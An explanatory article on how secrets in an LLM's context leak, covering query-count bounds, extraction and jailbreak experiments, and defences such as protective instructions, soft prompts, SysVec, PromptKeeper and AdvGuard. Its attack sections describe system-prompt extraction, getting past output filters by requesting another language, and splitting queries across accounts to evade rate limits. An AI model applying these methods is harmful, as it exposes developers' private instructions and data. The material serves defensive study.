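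Avoidance can be as visible in a story as in a list of digits. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to avoid anything associated with its secret word, it set at least 10 of 15 stories in a lighthouse. The one story whose secret word was "lighthouse" took place in a hospital waiting room, so anyone who had read a few of the others could have guessed the word.

Holtzman and West conclude that all seven models leak, which is probably too strong. Each model's score comes from 420 comparisons, but these reuse the same 15 stories, and the statistical test treats the comparisons as independent. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42% and 45%, which may be due to chance. The effect was also weaker when the researchers drew nouns at random from a frequency list than when they chose the words themselves. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 78% to 63%.

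Replies to everyday requests can carry some information about a number too. Fairoze and colleagues gave models a one-digit secret and sent them 178 requests that real users had written to chatbots. After they removed every digit from the replies, a decoder recovered the secret in 61% of 80 test cases on Claude Opus 4.6, against 10% by chance. On GPT-5.4, the length of the reply alone was enough to identify the secret 41% of the time. But a single digit was the smallest secret they tried, and replies to the open-ended requests they wrote themselves revealed nothing about a two-digit secret.

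Realistic contexts weaken the effect on most models. When the researchers moved the two-digit secret from an explicit announcement to one line of a memory file that also contained other numbers and a biography, recovery fell from 38% to 3% on Claude Opus 4.6 but stayed at about 60% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the same test with four digits, recovery was at most 2.3% on either model, which is far above chance but far below the 82% in the main experiment.

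Nobody has yet recovered a free-text secret such as an address from unrelated replies. Fairoze and colleagues leave this to later work because their method needs a finite set of possible answers. A customer who had already narrowed the address to three possibilities would have an easier task, closer to detecting whether a known fact is in a user's profile. The bookshop's drawer number is therefore at greater risk than the supplier's address, especially if the assistant will write lists of random numbers for anyone who asks. The owner can remove the risk to the drawer number completely by leaving it out of the context.

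## How many questions does an attacker need?

The number of queries an attacker needs depends on how many values the secret could have and how much each reply reveals about it. In information theory, these two quantities set a lower bound for any attack. In experiments on models from 2024 and early 2025, attackers needed far fewer queries when they could see token probabilities or the model's reasoning.

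### Bits per reply

Mutual information is the average number of bits that one reply reveals about a secret. For a secret $T$ and a reply $Z$, it is

$$I(Z;T) = \sum_{t,z} P(t,z)\,\log_2 \frac{P(t,z)}{P(t)\,P(z)}$$

The fraction compares how often a secret and a reply occur together to how often they would by chance. If the replies don't depend on the secret, every fraction is 1 and $I$ is zero. $I$ is at most the number of bits in the secret.

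The bookshop's spare key is in one of ten drawers, so the drawer number is a secret of $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits. An assistant that states the number reveals all 3.32 bits in one answer. The assistant in the raffle example, which gives the secret digit 5% of the time instead of 10%, reveals only about 0.024 bits with each digit it gives.

### The minimum number of queries

In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) derive a minimum number of questions from Fano's inequality, a standard result from the 1950s. They assume that there are $K$ equally likely secrets, that each reply reveals $I$ bits, and that the attacker accepts a probability $\varepsilon$ of guessing wrong.

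The attacker starts with $\log_2 K$ bits of uncertainty, and $N$ replies remove at most $N \times I$ of them. Some uncertainty may remain at the end, because the attacker is allowed to be wrong sometimes. It takes at most one bit to settle whether the guess is right and, in the fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases where it is wrong, at most another $\log_2 K$ bits to find the right answer. The replies have to supply the rest, so

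$$N \geq \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K - 1}{I}$$

For a four-digit PIN, $\log_2 K$ is 13.3 bits. If each reply reveals half a bit, an attacker with a 10% error rate needs at least $(0.9 \times 13.3 - 1)/0.5 \approx 22$ queries. The table gives the minimum for three secrets at the same error rate.

| Secret | Bits | Half a bit per reply | 0.1 bits per reply | 0.01 bits per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
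| Drawer number (10 values) | 3.3 | 4 | 20 | 199 |
| Four-digit PIN | 13.3 | 22 | 110 | 1,096 |
| Nine-digit number | 29.9 | 52 | 260 | 2,591 |

A nine-digit number has 100,000 times as many possible values as a PIN, but at half a bit per reply the minimum is only 30 queries higher, because each doubling of the possible values adds just one bit. Lowering the attacker's error rate to 1% also adds little, raising the minimum for the PIN from 22 queries to 25.

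The bound can also show how much a model must have leaked. Bhardwaj and colleagues recovered 24 of 50 PINs using about 20 lists per PIN, so each list must have revealed at least about a quarter of a bit on average.

In the conference version of their paper, Kaneko and Baldwin state that this bound assumes the replies are independent once the secret is fixed. That assumption doesn't quite fit an attacker who adapts each question to the earlier replies, because a question that reveals little at first may reveal a lot once the attacker has narrowed down the possible secrets. The bound still holds if $I$ is the most that any question could reveal at any stage.

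A lower bound rules out faster attacks, but it doesn't show that any attack works. Suppose an assistant's replies depend only on whether the PIN is odd or even. Each reply can then reveal one bit, and the bound gives a minimum of 11 queries. But every reply reveals the same bit, so the attacker still has 5,000 candidates after a thousand replies. In the raffle example, the attacker can get much closer to the bound. The minimum is 83 digits for a 10% error rate, and the customer would be 90% sure of the drawer after about 106 digits if the counts were as tidy as in the earlier example.

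### A shorter formula that can fail

Kaneko and Baldwin's main result is a simpler formula,

$$N \geq \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I}$$

which doesn't include the number of possible secrets. They present it as a minimum for every kind of secret, but it fails for small ones. Suppose a customer asks whether the bookshop's assistant may offer discounts at all, and the assistant answers truthfully. This yes-or-no secret is worth one bit, the reply reveals all of it, and one query is enough. At a 1% error rate, the formula gives $\log_2(100)/1$, or 6.6, so the customer would supposedly need seven.

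One step of Kaneko and Baldwin's proof is wrong. They argue that less than $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits of uncertainty remain at the end, and conclude that the replies must have revealed at least that much. But the replies only have to reveal the difference between the uncertainty at the start and at the end. For a yes-or-no secret, this is never more than one bit, and at a 1% error rate it is about 0.92 bits.

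If the secret has many possible values, the shorter formula gives a valid but weak minimum. At a 1% error rate, the shorter formula follows from the longer one once the secret has more than about 210 possible values. For the PIN, with half a bit per reply and a 10% error rate, the shorter formula gives a minimum of 7 queries, while the longer one gives 22.

The formula does describe fairly well how the number of queries grows when each reply is only weak evidence. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) studies how many independent samples are needed to tell which of two distributions produced them. If the two distributions are equally likely initially and overlap heavily, the number is proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. If they don't overlap at all, as with the question about discounts, one sample is enough for any error rate.

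For example, suppose an assistant opens with a greeting 60% of the time if the answer to some yes-or-no question is yes, and 40% of the time if it is no. Each reply reveals about 0.029 bits. A customer who counts the greetings and goes with the majority needs about 130 replies for a 1% error rate and about 340 for 0.01%. The shorter formula gives 229 and 458. The formula is roughly right that making errors a hundred times rarer takes about 200 more replies, but even here it isn't a true minimum, because the customer needs fewer replies than it gives.

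This pattern also depends on the two answers being equally likely at the start. Pensia and colleagues show that if one answer is rare, the attacker may need far fewer samples than the formula predicts.

### What attacks needed in practice

Kaneko and Baldwin counted the queries in attacks on seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. In the three tasks they studied, the attacker tried to recover a system prompt, get a harmful reply through a jailbreak, or make a model reproduce an article it had been made to forget through unlearning. According to the description of the set-up, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1 were used only in the jailbreak task, so the results for system prompts come from the other five models.

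A recovered prompt or article counted as a success if its word-overlap score with the original was at least 0.80. A jailbreak counted as a success if an automatic filter flagged the reply as harmful. The researchers stopped each attack after 2,000 queries. They compared attacks in which the attacker saw only the answer, the answer with token probabilities, the answer with the model's reasoning, or all three.

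| What the attacker sees | Queries needed, roughly |
|---|---|
| Answer text only | A thousand |
| Answer and token probabilities | A hundred |
| Answer and reasoning | A few dozen |

These round figures come from the paper's abstract, and other parts of the paper give different ones. In the results, showing both the probabilities and the reasoning reduces the number of queries about tenfold. In the conclusion, showing either one lowers the typical number of queries for a jailbreak from thousands to tens, which is hard to reconcile with a limit of 2,000. The extra information seems to have made these attacks at least several times faster.

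The researchers also tested whether the number of queries falls in proportion as the leak grows. They plotted both on logarithmic scales, where a slope of −1 means that doubling the leak halves the number of queries. Attacks that adapted to earlier replies had slopes between −1.03 and −0.97 for all seven models. Attacks that only reworded the same request, without using what the replies revealed, needed far more queries. Their slopes were between −0.32 and 0.26, so a larger leak helped them little or not at all. Adapting doesn't always help, though. Fairoze and colleagues found that it raised the recovery of four-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6 but lowered it on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

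The slopes near −1 support the theory less strongly than they appear to. In these experiments, $I$ is the amount of information a reply reveals about whether the attack succeeds, not about the hidden text. Success is a yes-or-no outcome, so it carries at most one bit, even if the target is a long system prompt. The shorter formula can fail in such cases, so the slopes show a pattern in these attacks rather than confirm a proven minimum. Kaneko and Baldwin also had to estimate $I$ with a small trained network. This method tends to underestimate $I$, which would make a service look safer than it is.

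The models are also old, and the newest, Llama 4, came out in April 2025. Only DeepSeek-R1 was trained to write out its reasoning before answering. The researchers got GPT-4o mini and OLMo 2 to do so by asking for step-by-step answers. The figure of a few dozen queries may therefore not apply to current reasoning models.

Cui and colleagues tested newer models with private details planted in the context, comparing attacks that used token probabilities with attacks that didn't. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

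| Model | Text only, first try | With probabilities, first try | Text only, five tries | With probabilities, five tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69.5 | 73.4 | 93.9 | 91.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 60.5 | 44.8 | 89.6 | 69.3 |

The probabilities made little difference on GPT-5.4, and on the smaller model the attack did worse with them. The comparison favoured the text-only attack, which could make up to 20 guesses at the private detail after each reply, while the attack using probabilities had to give a single answer. An attacker can always ignore the probabilities, so showing them can't have made the secret harder to find, and the attack that used them must have been less effective on the smaller model. Still, these results show no sign of the tenfold reduction in questions that Kaneko and Baldwin found.

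### What a service displays

Customers of commercial chatbots normally see neither token probabilities nor the model's full reasoning, so the first row of Kaneko and Baldwin's results, about a thousand queries, is now the most relevant to them. Hiding the probabilities only slows an attack, because an attacker can still estimate them by repeating questions.

Halving a leak doubles the minimum number of queries an attacker needs, whether the leak is large or small, and if the leak is zero, no number of queries is enough. Kaneko and Baldwin suggest instead that there is a threshold. They write that the number of queries grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$ if a service leaks almost nothing, but that even a small leak reduces this to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the researchers' university in Abu Dhabi, repeats the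 claim. Neither formula has such a threshold, so a company can't assume that a leak below some level is harmless, though a smaller leak gives it more time.

Kaneko and Baldwin varied two settings that control how freely a model picks less likely tokens. Making replies less random also reduced leakage and raised the number of queries an attacker needed, but it can make a chatbot repetitive. The measurements leave out other signals, such as the time a service takes to reply, which MBZUAI notes can also give information away.

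### Rate limits and several accounts

MBZUAI describes the leak as a budget. If a service reveals $I$ bits per query and allows $N$ queries an hour, an attacker learns at most $N \times I$ bits an hour. A company that knew both numbers could work out how long a secret would stay safe.

Suppose the bookshop allows each customer 20 messages a day, and each reply reveals half a bit about a four-digit PIN in the system prompt. An attacker needs at least 22 messages, so with one account they can't finish until the second day. With two accounts, they could finish on the first day by combining the replies, which all depend on the same system prompt. To protect the PIN, the shop would have to limit what all customers together can learn about it, or notice that several accounts are working together. A limit on each account is more useful for protecting that customer's stored memories, because the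 assistant doesn't put those memories in the context when it answers other people.

Counting messages can also understate how much an attacker learns. A customer who asks for a hundred raffle digits in one message uses one query, but the reply may reveal up to 2.4 bits about the drawer, a hundred times as much as a single digit. Limiting the total length of the replies would come closer to limiting the information they reveal.

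The shop also can't limit the queries an attacker uses to prepare. An attacker who trains a decoder, as Fairoze and colleagues did, sends the training queries through a separate account with the provider, so the shop never sees them. The shop's limit applies only to the attack itself, which takes far fewer messages.

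## What protects hidden instructions and data?

The only complete protection for a secret is to keep it out of the model's context. Jiang, Jin and He (2024) point out in *PromptKeeper* that a system prompt is perfectly private only if the model never receives it, in which case it can't steer the model. Every other defence reduces leaks without ending them, and several make the application less useful. Some also require access to the model's internals, so a business like the fictional bookshop, which rents its model from another company, can't use them.

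All of these defences concern text in the context. To protect data that a model could memorise, developers have to act at the training stage, for example by removing duplicates from the training data.

### Instructions not to disclose

The simplest defence is a sentence in the system prompt telling the model to keep its instructions private, which any developer can easily add. It works fairly well against attackers who haven't prepared for it. When Li and colleagues added such an instruction to the long prompts they had studied, all their attacks became much weaker, but none of those attacks was designed to get past a defence. The wording also matters. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (2026) covered 46 protected prompts and seven families of models. Rewording the protective instructions reduced leaks substantially on commercial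 models, but less on Llama-3-8B, a small open model.

#### Attention drift

In the survey by Yang and colleagues, protective instructions failed in most of the public applications that had them. The researchers attribute this to "attention drift", in which the model's attention moves from the protective instruction to the hostile query as it starts to reply.

Attention determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. The model gives every earlier token $i$ a score $\ell_i$ and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

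$$a_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

Yang and colleagues compared the average weight on the tokens of the protective instruction, $A_{\text{def}}$, with the average weight on those of the hostile query, $A_{\text{adv}}$:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{A_{\text{def}}}{A_{\text{def}} + A_{\text{adv}}}$$

One study tested three small open models on 200,000 cases each, combining 10 system prompts, 100 protective instructions and 200 hostile queries. The ratio tended to be lower when the model leaked the prompt than when it refused, and this difference was already present at the first token of the reply.

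Yang and colleagues also traced where the query gains its advantage. The model's internal representations of the query's tokens and the instruction's tokens hardly differed, but the query's tokens had higher scores. They attribute this gap to the query being closer in meaning to what the model is about to write. The gap widened sharply when the exponential turned scores into weights. On Mistral-7B, for example, 8.7% of the query's tokens had a score of zero or more, compared with 5.8% of the instruction's, and these scores averaged 0.62 and 0.52. The difference between those averages gives a token only about 10% more weight, so a few tokens with much higher scores probably account for most of the widening.

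Yang and colleagues describe attention drift both as a "root cause" of leaks and as "associated" with them, but their measurements support only the second description. A model that is going to comply with a request would naturally attend to it, so the drift could be an effect of compliance rather than its cause. The ratio also comes from the model's last layer, where the output may already be determined. To show that drift causes leaks, researchers would have to change only the attention and see whether the leaks stop.

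### Seven defences compared

Yang and colleagues also built LeakBench, a test of how well defences protect a prompt and how much they harm the application. It has 50 system prompts based on real ones, 200 hostile queries for each of the same three models and about 5,000 ordinary questions. A language model scores leakage and usefulness from 1 to 10, where usefulness means the quality of the answers and how well they follow the system prompt. The table shows the published scores averaged over the models.

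| Defence | Type | Leakage (lower is better) | Usefulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random insertion | Changes to the prompt's wording | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| Repeated prefix | Changes to the prompt's wording | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| Fake prompt | Changes to the prompt's wording | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| Only local lookup | Changes to the prompt's wording | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| PromptKeeper | Check on the reply | 3.7 | 4.7 |
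| PromptObfuscation (two models) | Replacement of the text | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| SysVec | Replacement of the text | 1.4 | 4.2 |

None of the seven defenses achieves both low leakage and high usefulness. The comparison doesn't include an undefended application, so it doesn't show how much the four changes in wording help. PromptKeeper's average leakage score combines very different results. It scored about 2.5 on two models but 5.9 on Llama-3.1-8B, which is no better than the changes in wording.

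### Strengthening the instruction

Yang and colleagues designed their own defence, AREA, to reverse attention drift. It keeps the system prompt and the protective instruction as ordinary text and adds a "soft prompt" after them. A soft prompt is a series of vectors (lists of numbers) in the place where the model would normally have the vectors for words. Training adjusts the soft prompt $z$ and leaves the model unchanged:

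$$z^* = \arg\min_z \big(\lambda_t \mathcal{L}_t + \lambda_b \mathcal{L}_b + \lambda_u \mathcal{L}_u\big)$$

The first term, $\mathcal{L}_t$, is small if the model attends more to the protective instruction than to the user's message when it starts its reply. The second is small if the model answers hostile queries with a fixed refusal. The third is small if its answers to ordinary questions stay close to those it gave without the defence. The weights $\lambda$ set how much each term counts.

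On LeakBench, AREA had an average leakage score of 1.7 and a usefulness score of 6.6, compared with 5.5 and 7.2 for a protective instruction alone. Yang and colleagues report that AREA improved usability by more than 33% over PromptObfuscation and SysVec. Training AREA took about nine minutes per prompt on one high-end processor, compared with 12 to 39 minutes for the other two methods. These results are good evidence that AREA works, but they don't prove that attention drift causes leaks, because the training also rewards refusals directly.

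AREA worked well against most attackers who knew about it. Four kinds of query aimed at its weak points had leakage scores of 6.1 to 7.5 without a defence and 1.0 to 1.3 with AREA. In the hardest test, a program repeatedly improved its queries by comparing the replies with the real prompt, which an outside attacker can't do. After 90 rounds, the replies had a similarity in meaning to the prompt of about 0.67, mostly because they paraphrased it.

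The bookshop can't use AREA, because training the soft prompt requires running the model and inserting vectors into it, and a company that rents a model through a programming interface can send only text. The platform or the model's provider could offer AREA to its customers.

#### A shield made of words

*PSM* (Jawad and Brunel, 2025) presents a defence for developers who can only send text to a model. The defence adds a short passage, called a shield, to the end of the system prompt. A language model writes five candidate shields, and a program tests each on 50 hostile queries and a set of ordinary questions. The model then receives the best shields so far, with their scores, and writes five more, for up to ten rounds.

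The program scores a shield $h$ by

$$L(h) + 100 \times \max(0,\ 0.9 - U(h))$$

where lower is better. $L$ measures how much of the prompt's wording appears in the replies, with most weight on the worst cases, and $U$ measures how close the answers stay to a set of reference answers, with the unprotected application at 1. A shield with a usefulness of 0.88 gets a penalty of 2, more than any reduction in leakage can make up for.

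The table shows the average percentage of attacks that recovered a full paraphrase of the prompt, as judged by a language model. The prompts resemble those of real applications, and none of the 59 attacks was among the 50 used to choose the shields.

| Model | No protection | Simple instruction | PSM shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 42 | 28 | 8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59 | 51 | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 11 | 4 |

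Zheng and colleagues reduced leaks by 18.4% with their own detailed instruction and called this the practical upper bound for wording alone. PSM reduced leaks by 81% to 92% in this test, so that bound looks too low, although the studies measured leaks differently.

These averages still understate what a persistent attacker could get. If each of the 59 attacks had an independent 8% chance of success, someone who tried them all would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Successes probably cluster on a few weak prompts, so the real figure should be lower, but it could still be well above 8%. The judge also counted a leak only when a paraphrase preserved the whole prompt's meaning, so a reply that revealed only the bookshop's discount limit would count as safe.

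The shields seem to have reduced the quality of answers only slightly, if at all. Usefulness was between 99.7% and 114.8% of the original, though it was measured only by similarity to reference answers that GPT-4o wrote. Searching for a shield takes many queries, but the developer does this in advance. Jawad and Brunel warn that a shield may fail against kinds of attack not used in the search.

### Replacing the text

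A model can't recite a prompt that isn't in its context. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *You Can’t Steal Nothing*, use this idea in SysVec, which removes the system prompt and adds a vector to the model's internal calculations instead. If $f^{1:\ell}$ stands for the first $\ell$ layers of the model and $f^{\ell+1:L}$ for the rest, the reply to a message $u$ comes from

$$f^{\ell+1:L}\big(f^{1:\ell}(u) + \alpha v\big)$$

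where $v$ is the vector and $\alpha$ its strength. To find $v$, the researchers collected answers that the model gave with and without the written prompt. They then adjusted the vector until it made the first kind of answer more likely and the second less likely.

The researchers tested SysVec on three small open models, using prompts from five applications. On Llama-3-8B, the most successful attack scored 8.4 out of 10 for leakage without a defence and 3.6 with SysVec. Answers to ordinary requests were nearly as good as with the written prompt. Removing a long prompt also saves computation, because the model no longer processes it with every message.

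SysVec scored much lower for usefulness on LeakBench than in the original study. The original study used 800 questions to fit the vector for each application and tested it on 200 others from the same model, GPT-4o. Questions from a different model lowered the usefulness scores by only 0.08 to 0.37 points, so the source of the questions probably isn't the main reason. LeakBench covers ten times as many prompts, and Yang and colleagues argue that a limited set of examples can't capture everything a complex prompt does. The leakage scores fit this explanation, because a vector that has captured less of the prompt can leak less of it. On Llama-2-7B, SysVec's leakage scores ranged from 1.2 to 3.4 across the attacks in the original study but averaged 1.1 on LeakBench. But the two studies used different attacks, so their scores aren't fully comparable.

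PromptObfuscation and ProxyPrompt also replace the original prompt. Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues present ProxyPrompt as an alternative to defences that attackers easily bypass or that need constant updates. Zheng and colleagues explain that ProxyPrompt requires the model's weights and a way to insert vectors in place of text, so developers who rent a model can't use it either.

Replacing the text with a vector also leaves its effects in place. If the vector makes the bookshop's assistant refuse discounts above 15%, a customer can still find the limit by asking for discounts of different sizes.

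### Checking the reply

An output filter can block any reply that shares, for example, five words in a row with the system prompt. The bookshop could run one, since it has both the prompt and the reply. Such a filter needs little computation but catches only copied wording. In Jawad and Brunel's tests, it reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4.1-mini from 59% to 3%. When the attacks asked for the prompt in another language, the rate fell only from 59% to 48%. Replies that leak a secret without stating it also pass the filter.

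A blocked reply can also give information away. If the filter blocks any reply that names the supplier's street, a customer with a list of likely streets could learn which one is right by seeing which reply it blocks. Jiang and colleagues therefore argue that a service should respond as if the original reply had never leaked anything.

Their defence, PromptKeeper, tests each reply before the customer sees it. It uses the average log-probability of the reply's $n$ tokens, given the system prompt $s$ and the message $u$:

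$$M(y) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid s, u, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

A model that has the prompt in its context can easily predict a reply that copies the prompt. The developer measures this predictability, $M$, in advance for replies that leak the prompt and for replies written without it, and fits a bell curve to each group. PromptKeeper checks which curve a new reply fits better. The standard setting is meant to let through at most 5% of leaking replies. If the reply fits the leaking curve better, the model answers again with a dummy prompt of similar length that contains only general instructions.

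On 79 real prompts, attacks on Llama-3.1-8B recovered text with an average similarity to the original of 91.0 out of 100 without a defence and 73.1 with PromptKeeper. The average was 73.2 when the model had no system prompt, so PromptKeeper removed almost all the leakage that this score can measure.

LeakBench reports that PromptKeeper flagged many harmless replies by mistake. Jiang and colleagues assume that harmless replies are all about equally predictable, but replies in real applications vary more. After each false alarm, an ordinary customer gets an answer from a model that doesn't have the shop's instructions. PromptKeeper also needs the probability of every token in the reply, so Jiang and colleagues tested it only on open models, and the bookshop couldn't run it on most commercial ones.

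### Adding noise to the probabilities

A service can make probing harder by adding random errors to the token probabilities. If it changes only the figures it displays, the text stays as good as before, but a user can average out the errors. For example, if each displayed figure is typically off by 5 percentage points, the average of 100 independent readings is typically off by only half a point. The service could prevent this by repeating the same error whenever a question is repeated, but slightly different questions would still give different errors. The errors would also affect honest users. A company that uses the probabilities to decide which answers need human review would misjudge some of them.

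To protect a secret from someone who sees only text, the service has to change the probabilities it uses to choose tokens. Crude changes quickly lower quality. If a model picks 1% of its tokens at random from its whole vocabulary, a 200-token reply contains two random tokens on average, and only 13% of such replies contain none.

A gentler method is to choose some tokens as if the secret weren't in the context. In the raffle example, choosing half of the digits this way would raise the secret digit's rate from 5% to 7.5%, closer to the 10% expected by chance. Each digit would then reveal about 0.005 bits instead of 0.024, and a 90% chance of finding the drawer would require at least about 366 digits instead of 83. This would do little harm to the assistant's answers if the service ignored only the drawer number. If it ignored the whole system prompt half the time, the assistant would often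 fail to follow the shop's rules. The method therefore avoids such harm only if the owner can say exactly which text is secret, and in that case the owner can usually remove it.

### Watching a series of questions

Filters on incoming messages can miss an attack that consists of many harmless-looking questions. General security filters also miss many direct attempts. Yang and colleagues found that DataSentinel, a detector for prompt injection, caught only 38.3% of the hostile queries in LeakBench. DataSentinel looks for text that takes over the model's task, and a request for hidden text may not do that.

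*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGuard, which checks a user's messages both individually and together. A small classifier first checks each message alone and blocks obvious attempts. AdvGuard then links each remaining message to the most similar earlier one, if the two are similar enough. Someone who keeps rephrasing the same request produces a growing group of closely linked messages. A statistical test picks out groups with unusually strong links, and a second classifier uses the pattern of links to predict whether each group is an attack or something harmless, such as someone revising an essay.

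In tests with one hostile message for every nine ordinary ones, AdvGuard caught between 91.1% and 100% of the hostile messages and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the ordinary ones. It caught at least 94% of attacks by an AI agent called LeakAgent, while two existing filters caught about 35% and 71%. It delayed each message by 33 milliseconds on average, which a customer wouldn't notice. An adaptive attacker recovered between 73% and 95% of prompts exactly without AdvGuard, and at most 1% when the researchers placed AdvGuard between the attacker and the model. The four models in that test were all small or old, including GPT-2.

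The false alarms could be a bigger problem in practice, because attacks are probably much rarer than one message in ten. If one in a thousand were hostile, then in 100,000 messages AdvGuard would catch about 95 of 100 attacks and, at its highest false-alarm rate, flag nearly 3,400 ordinary messages. That rate was below 1% in most of the tests with unrelated single questions, but 1.3% to 3.4% in real conversations. AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session once the second classifier flags a group, so a mistake can cut off a customer in the middle of an order.

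AdvGuard needs no access to the model, so the bookshop could install it. It would help against someone who keeps asking for the system prompt, but probably not against the customer who asked about discounts. That customer's questions look like ordinary shopping questions. The customer also asked each one in a new chat, and AdvGuard tracks each session separately. Nayan and colleagues exclude attackers who spread their questions over several accounts or sessions. AdvGuard also doesn't analyse messages as a group until it has linked 30 of them, and many applications reveal their prompts long before that. Until then, it relies on its first classifier, which on its own caught 95% or more of the hostile messages in one set of tests but only 69% in another.

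### Keeping secrets out of the context

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers to assume that users will learn what the system prompt contains. It states that a system prompt is neither a secret nor a security control, and that developers should keep passwords, access keys and descriptions of user permissions out of it. It also recommends checking the model's output with a separate system and enforcing permissions in ordinary code, which applies the same rule every time. OWASP warns that attackers can work out many of the prompt's rules by using the application, even if they never see the exact wording.

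The 2026 edition of the list renamed this risk "hidden context exposure" and, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, widened it to any context that users aren't meant to see, including memories and retrieved documents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that, for prompt injection, the new edition advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model may do and where its output may go.

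The bookshop's owner could follow this advice by reviewing each item in the context. The shop might also want the assistant to answer questions about orders.

| Item | Risky version | Safer version | What a customer can still learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's address | In the system prompt | In the order system, which forwards requests itself | That the shop has a supplier |
| Discount limit | The prompt forbids more than 15% | Code sets the discount from the order record | Which discounts people receive |
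| Drawer with the spare key | In the system prompt | On a note for the staff | Nothing |
| Orders | The assistant can search all orders and has to decide whom to tell | Code loads only the orders of the customer who has logged in | Their own orders |
| Tone and recommendation rules | In the system prompt | In the system prompt | Most of the rules |

When a customer wants an out-of-print title, the assistant now passes the title and the customer's number from the order system to a program. The program looks up the supplier's address, sends the request and returns only a confirmation. No prompt can extract the address from the assistant, because the model never receives it. The program must not include the address in its confirmation or in an error message, since both go into the model's context.

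Developers can protect access keys the same way. For the travel planner whose mapping key leaked, a program on the developer's server could hold the key, request the route and give the model only the directions.

The discount is harder to hide, because customers have to know what they are getting. In the original design, the owner relied on the model to keep the limit secret and to obey it. A customer who talked the assistant into promising 50% might have received it. In the new design, the assistant can only submit an order number and a type of complaint. The code then checks the order and sets the discount, perhaps 10% for a late parcel and 15% for a damaged book. Customers who compare their discounts can still work out the limit, but knowing it doesn't get anyone a bigger discount.

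This protection also has drawbacks. The owner needs a programmer, and each new task may need another small program. The assistant also becomes less flexible, since it can't offer a generous discount in a case the code doesn't cover. And some private information still has to be in the context, because an assistant can't explain a customer's order without the record of it. The code must therefore give the assistant only that customer's records.

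### Should system prompts be public?

Once the secrets are removed, a prompt is mostly rules and careful wording. Some companies publish theirs. Anthropic has published system prompts for Claude, and xAI has published them for Grok. Google's and OpenAI's open-source programming tools also include their prompts. Other companies' prompts end up in public collections without their consent, often within hours of a new version's release, according to the personal blog tianpan.co (2026).

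The main argument for publishing prompts is that users can see how a company has told its product to treat them. Many of the commercial prompts that Lin and colleagues audited contained instructions that work against users, which the companies had no reason to disclose. Publishing also makes a developer less likely to leave a password or an address in the prompt. Secrecy may not last anyway. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) repeats an early extraction study's advice that developers shouldn't regard prompts as "secret sauce", because models reveal them easily.

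The argument against publishing a prompt is that a good one can take a lot of work to write, and a competitor can copy it in seconds. Anthropic and xAI lose little by publishing theirs, since a competitor who has the prompt still lacks the model. A small developer who rents the same model as everyone else may have little besides the prompt to sell. For that developer, even an imperfect defence is worthwhile if it makes copying the prompt take more work than writing a new one. Publishing can also help attackers, because someone who has read a platform's rules for recognising attacks can design requests that those rules don't cover.

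The case for openness is strongest for instructions that affect users, such as an order to hide that the assistant is an AI or to favour certain products, while the case for secrecy is strongest for wording that makes the product work better. A company could publish only the instructions that affect users, but users would have to trust it to decide honestly which those are. Even a fully published prompt can be out of date, as Claude 3's probably was when Zhang and colleagues extracted it, so outsiders still have to probe a model to learn which instructions it is following today.
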